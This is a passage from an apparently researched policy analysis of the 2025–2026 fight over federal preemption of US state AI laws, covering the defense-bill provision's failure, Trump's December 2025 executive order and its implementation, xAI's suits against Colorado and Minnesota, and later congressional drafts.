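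Conservative opponents mostly campaigned separately and combined children's safety with states' rights and distrust of large technology companies.

A carefully written provision might have divided these groups. Exempting child-safety laws would have met the main concern of many parents and conservatives but left SB 53 open to preemption. Making SB 53's requirements the national maximum would have preserved much of what AI safety groups wanted, while civil rights groups could have lost Colorado's law. The reported drafts included versions of both ideas. Since no text was public, nobody had to choose between them, and every group could reasonably prepare for a ban that would block the laws it supported.

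### The provision comes out

Senior members of the armed services committees had resisted the measure from the first week. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the top Democrat on the Senate committee, called it a giveaway to Big Tech. The Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* reports that Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired the House committee, objected on procedural grounds. Rogers said negotiators usually added outside measures to the defense bill only with the agreement of the "four corners", the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the relevant committee in each chamber, and that these four did not agree on this one. He later told Politico that the idea had "lost its momentum" and lacked support.

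On 2 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in". He added that the White House was working with members of both chambers to find "something that works but preserves states' rights", according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. Later that day Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, but that "we're still looking at other places, because there's still an interest", according to a Bloomberg story carried in Insurance Journal, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

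The armed services committees released the final text on the night of Sunday 7 December, three days later than planned. It ran to more than 3,000 pages and did not preempt state AI laws, as MeriTalk confirms. It also left out the GAIN AI Act, the chip export measure that Sacks had opposed. The House passed the bill 312–112 on 10 December and the Senate passed it 77–20 on 17 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). Trump signed it the next day.

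### Why it failed

The most direct explanation is that the armed services committees resisted. Rogers's standard required the senior Democrats on the two commerce committees to consent to preemption. One of them, Maria Cantwell, had moved with Blackburn to strike the moratorium in July. The standard was only a custom, and party leaders could have tried to override it, but they would have had to overrule a Republican chairman in the last days of negotiation on his own bill.

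The 60-vote threshold gave Democrats a second way to stop preemption. When the Senate voted on 15 December to end debate on the bill without preemption, 76 senators voted yes, according to The Lobby's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Republicans held 53 seats, so at least 23 of those votes came from outside the party. If 17 of those 23 senators had followed Markey and Warren's advice, the bill would have stalled. They might not have, because the bill also supported a military pay raise, but Republican leaders had little reason to test them. Everett had reported on 1 December that congressional leaders would not let the AI dispute stop the defense bill from passing, so even an uncertain threat was useful.

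Republican divisions made both obstacles harder to overcome. Some of the best-known objections came from Republicans. If the party had been united, Scalise could have blamed Democrats for holding up the troops' pay over a few state AI laws. Thune's remark about states' rights suggests that the White House was still trying to satisfy members of its own party. It is hard to know how many Republicans in Congress would have voted no, since they never voted on the measure.

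The lack of a text probably did less damage by itself. Without one, supporters could not show a worried governor which state laws would survive, and opponents assumed the worst from the summer's version. But the leaders had probably not agreed on a text, and an early draft would have given each group of opponents something specific to attack.

The disagreement over a federal standard was more basic. Attorneys general, state technology officials and many Democrats objected to blocking state laws with nothing to replace them. A serious federal bill could have won over some of them, but not every opponent. Bonta wanted states to be free to exceed any federal rules, and Greene opposed limits on the states in principle. A standard as comprehensive as Lieu's would also have taken far longer than the roughly two weeks supporters had.

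Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blames the supporters' strategy. It argues that Scalise, Cruz and the industry groups behind them were probably willing to negotiate, but united their opponents by first asking for preemption without a meaningful federal standard. It says they "overplayed their hand" and would have to concede more next time. This explanation fits the summer's attempt well but is less certain for November, when some drafts did contain federal rules. Still, the supporters never offered such rules publicly, and Leamer was defending preemption without new federal protections, so opponents had good reason to think Congress would get a proposal without them. Transformer also claims that "almost everyone" prefers federal to state regulation, which is hard to reconcile with Bonta's letter or Greene's statement.

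Scalise's explanation that preemption only needed a different bill has some support, since the negotiators also left out other contested measures, including housing legislation and a ban on a central bank digital currency, which House leaders had promised to conservatives. But Scalise also called preemption "a bill that you have to build a separate coalition on", which comes close to admitting that it lacked enough support of its own. Preemption had also failed in the budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. In June 2026 the White House and its allies in Congress were still looking for another bill to attach it to, and DeSantis was still calling preemption without a federal framework "amnesty for Big Tech", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026). The defense bill was poorly suited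 to preemption, but the supporters' larger problem was that they had not settled what Congress would put in place of the state laws.

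## The executive order and what came of it

On the morning of 8 December 2025, hours after the armed services committees released a defense bill without preemption, Trump announced that he would act without Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He’ll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules* (2025) reports that he wrote on social media, "I will be doing a ONE RULE Executive Order this week." MLex's *Trump says 'one rule' AI order targeting states is imminent* (2025) quotes his warning in the same post that American leadership in AI "won't last long" if 50 states, "many of them bad actors", are involved in rules and approvals. None of the main state laws in the dispute required companies to get approval for a product.

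Trump signed the order on Thursday 11 December with Sacks, Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick beside him. "We want to have one central source of approval," he told reporters, according to The Vibes' *Trump seeks single national standard for AI with new executive order* (2025). The order told federal agencies to pressure the states while Congress worked on a national standard, but it did not itself create a central source of approval.

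### What the order required

The official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets out seven tasks.

| Task | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court | Attorney General | 10 January 2026 (30 days) |
| Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | Secretary of Commerce | 11 March 2026 (90 days) |
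| Issue a notice denying some BEAD money to states with laws on the list | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 (90 days) |
| Decide which other discretionary grants can carry a similar condition | All agencies | None |
| Start considering a federal disclosure standard that preempts state ones | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the Commerce list |
| Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state AI laws | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 11 March 2026 (90 days) |
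| Write a preemption proposal for Congress | White House advisers on AI and on science | None |

Much of this depended on the Commerce list. At a minimum, Commerce had to name laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may violate the Constitution by forcing companies to disclose information. The second category could include SB 53.

States on the list would lose BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over for purposes other than building networks. For other grants, an agency could ask a state to sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while the grant lasted, which would in effect be a moratorium.

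### The November draft and the signed version

Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, calls the signed order virtually identical in substance to the draft that leaked in November, but finds some telling changes. The draft criticized SB 53 by name, mocked the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk, and blamed such laws on people pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. The final version dropped all of this and criticized only Colorado's law by name. Bullock concluded that an attack on SB 53 had gone from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

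The signed order also added an exception for child safety, which the draft had not mentioned. The proposal to Congress must not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions answered some of the Republican governors' complaints, but they apply only to the proposal. The task force could still sue over a child-safety law, and an agency could withhold a grant because of one. Some conservative commentators thought agencies would leave such laws alone anyway. Bullock doubted that a policy of exempting all child-safety laws could work, since a state could recast many of the laws the White House disliked as child-safety laws.

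### Why an order cannot void a state law

A president can direct federal agencies, but only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can make federal law that overrides state law, and nothing in the order contradicts this. The law firm Baker Botts told companies to keep complying with state AI laws, because even a law on the Commerce list would stay in force until a court blocked it, which could take months or years. The order therefore depended on the strength of several legal theories. Colorado's act is a useful test of them because it is the only state law named in the order.

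The order first suggests suing states for burdening interstate commerce. Andreessen Horowitz had made this argument in September 2025, saying that state AI laws impose heavy costs on companies across the country and do little for safety. Bullock thinks the argument would probably fail. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives unless it deliberately favors the state's own businesses over outsiders, and even supporters of the argument usually concede that the AI laws they dislike don't do this.

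They rely instead on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets courts strike down a law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The law in *Pike* made companies pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona, purely to help the state's growers. Colorado could cite a different benefit, protecting residents from discrimination in jobs and housing, and judges are reluctant to tell a legislature that such a benefit is too small. Bullock accepts that some other state AI law might fail this test, particularly one that exempted local companies.

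The argument that existing federal law preempts state AI laws looks even weaker. The order says Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" may force AI models to produce false results so that protected groups do not fare worse. Under this theory, a company that obeyed Colorado's law would deceive its customers and violate the FTC Act, which would override the state law. But Colorado's act covered only discrimination that was already "unlawful", so it could require a false output only if some other valid law did. A company could also avoid deceiving anyone by explaining how its system works. Bullock found no case in which the FTC had used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

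The administration could more plausibly complain that a company afraid of being sued over unequal results may adjust its model more than the law requires, and that some of those adjustments could make the model less accurate. Bullock, who calls the Colorado act "a pretty bad law", criticizes its heavy paperwork. These are good reasons for Colorado to amend the act, as it did, but they do not show that federal law had already displaced it.

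The FCC has even less authority to preempt state AI laws, because Congress gave it power over telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Courts have also become less willing to let agencies find large new powers in old statutes. Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption, called the attempt to use the FCC's statute this way "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

The grant conditions were the most serious threat. Congress set a formula for dividing BEAD money among the states and did not tell the Commerce Department to consider their AI laws. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement, partly because Congress had not authorized that condition. States could make the same argument about BEAD, but the BEAD statute gives the government unusual protection. In most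 challenges brought under it, a court can overturn a funding decision only for corruption, fraud or misconduct.

Bullock cites an estimate that more than $21 billion in non-deployment funds was at stake, about half the program. Even a state that expected to win in court might drop an AI bill to avoid waiting years for its share. Colorado could expect to be on the list because the order named it as an example. But the pressure would be greatest on poorer, rural and mostly Republican states, few of which had passed the laws the White House most disliked.

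### What the agencies delivered

The Justice Department set up the task force on 9 January, a day early. The other agencies with fixed deadlines missed them. *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported in late April that Commerce had published neither its list nor its BEAD notice and that the FTC had not issued its statement. A White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months.

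Commerce had published neither document by 22 June, according to a commentary by Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). No state could have lost BEAD money under the order before then, because no notice defined which states were ineligible. The FCC's 90-day period had not begun either. It is unclear whether Commerce published either document later in the year.

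The FTC proposed a policy statement more than three months late and took comments until 31 July. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the FTC would treat it as deceptive for a company to steer an AI system toward undisclosed aims, including ideological ones, when users expect something else. The FTC argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

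Colorado had already repealed the original act, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The FTC's proposal names the narrower law that replaced it and warns companies that obeying a state law is no defense, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. In their comment, state attorneys general agreed that consumers value accurate AI but said the FTC had wrongly implied that state and federal laws cannot coexist (State Attorneys General, 2026). Even a final statement would only announce how the FTC interprets its own statute, and a court could disagree.

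### How the states responded

The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported on the day of the signing that California had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, and that its officials were worried. The order did not stop New York from enacting its frontier AI law later in December.

Six months later, Levy (2026) wrote in the Associated Press story *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were "increasingly" regulating AI. Their new bills dealt with chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI and the prevention of catastrophes. The bills were narrower than earlier attempts to hold developers responsible for bias, which Levy attributed mainly to governors who had vetoed or derailed those attempts as too hard on the industry. The order may have made governors more cautious, though some, such as Polis,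 had doubts well before it.

Direct pressure from the White House may have mattered more than the order's formal provisions. Axios reported that White House officials were calling legislators in Republican states to seek changes to AI bills the officials disliked, and described the result as "whack-a-mole". The White House contacted Florida's House speaker, Daniel Perez, among others. Such pressure works best on politicians who want the president's support, so it could have little effect in California or New York.

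### Colorado and Minnesota in court

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 to stop the state's AI Act before it took effect on 30 June. Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case. It argued that the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, because it made companies prevent unintended differences in results between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department did not rely on interstate commerce or preemption, the two grounds the order names. Sacks defended the department's move by saying that AI models "should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

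Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, quickly agreed not to enforce the act against xAI while the court considered the company's request for an injunction, the law firm Jenner & Block reports. On 27 April the judge barred Colorado from acting on any violation that occurred before the court ruled on that request, or within 14 days afterward, according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026). Polis signed the replacement in May.

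Jung counts this as the task force's first win, which is generous. The judge had not decided whether the act was constitutional, and the Justice Department did not answer when Axios asked whether the case was part of the task force's work. The suit probably added to the pressure on Colorado's legislators, but they had already delayed the act once, and Polis had long wanted to be rid of it.

In May 2026 Minnesota banned apps and websites that let users create fake nude or sexual images of people, with penalties of up to $500,000. Legislators approved the ban by 197 votes to 1. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. The law made a company liable whether or not it knew what its users were doing, and had no exception for people who altered pictures of themselves.

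On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which let it comment without joining the case. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*, the department took no position on the injunction but argued that Minnesota went much further than federal law, which covers only people who act knowingly and only images made without an adult's consent. It said the ban could apply, for example, to an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It also quoted Trump's order on the danger of "50 discordant" state standards.

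Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, said people had used such apps to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also protects adults, so it is not purely a child-safety law. Still, the filing supports Bullock's warning that the order's exception for child safety did not bind the Justice Department in court.

Judge Donovan Frank refused the injunction on 4 September. He found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He added that xAI would have sued sooner if it had truly feared irreparable harm. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes that he did not decide the First Amendment question.

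MPR News (2026) reported that xAI gave notice of an appeal to the Eighth Circuit. A federal appeals court has since sided with the company and paused the ban, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Enforcement stopped, at least for a time, in both cases. Each time, a company sued and the federal government came in later to support it. Jung expects the department to find it harder to win cases it starts alone.

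### Back to Congress

The White House sent Congress its four-page legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking for a law to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". The framework was closer to a list of priorities than to a bill, and Axios thought Republicans would struggle to fit all of it into one bill that Democrats could also support. By then, members of Congress were writing their own proposals.

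Blackburn, who had helped defeat the July moratorium, released a draft the same month called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would preempt state laws that conflict with its provisions, leaving states some room to act on matters it does not cover. The draft matched her demand in July that federal protections come first.

Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, took a gentler approach. Their Future of AI Innovation Act would give a permanent legal basis to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would help agencies write voluntary guidance. Jung argues that this would let federal agencies implicitly preempt state laws by taking over the whole field. That seems doubtful, because a state can usually require something that federal guidance only recommends.

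Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most detailed proposal in June. Their draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone and laws on how people sell or use AI products.

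Under that draft, Colorado could probably have kept its rules for employers and landlords, and Minnesota could probably have kept its ban on nudification apps. The draft would probably have blocked most of California's SB 53 for three years, but it would also have given the largest developers federal duties on the same subject. The House's May 2025 proposal, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, had covered the use of AI as well as its development and created no federal duties in their place.

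The unpublished drafts of November 2025 are harder to compare. By June, the proposed federal rules were in writing and had a Democrat's support, so state officials could check which laws would survive. This answered the attorneys general's complaint that Congress was offering nothing in return, but it did not satisfy those who, like Bonta, wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

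The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat and one of the commission's co-chairs, had denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt the states. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, argued that any preemption should be "construed narrowly", with doubtful cases decided in the states' favor.

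In October, however, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Although the company wanted to protect state authority, the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

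In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that Cantwell published a framework for catastrophic risks in October, and that on the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

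Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, after candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI's effects on jobs, electricity bills and children. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that AI will be at the top of the new Congress's agenda in January 2027. Supporters of preemption, who already needed Democratic votes in the Senate, will from January also need Democratic leaders to bring a bill to the floor.
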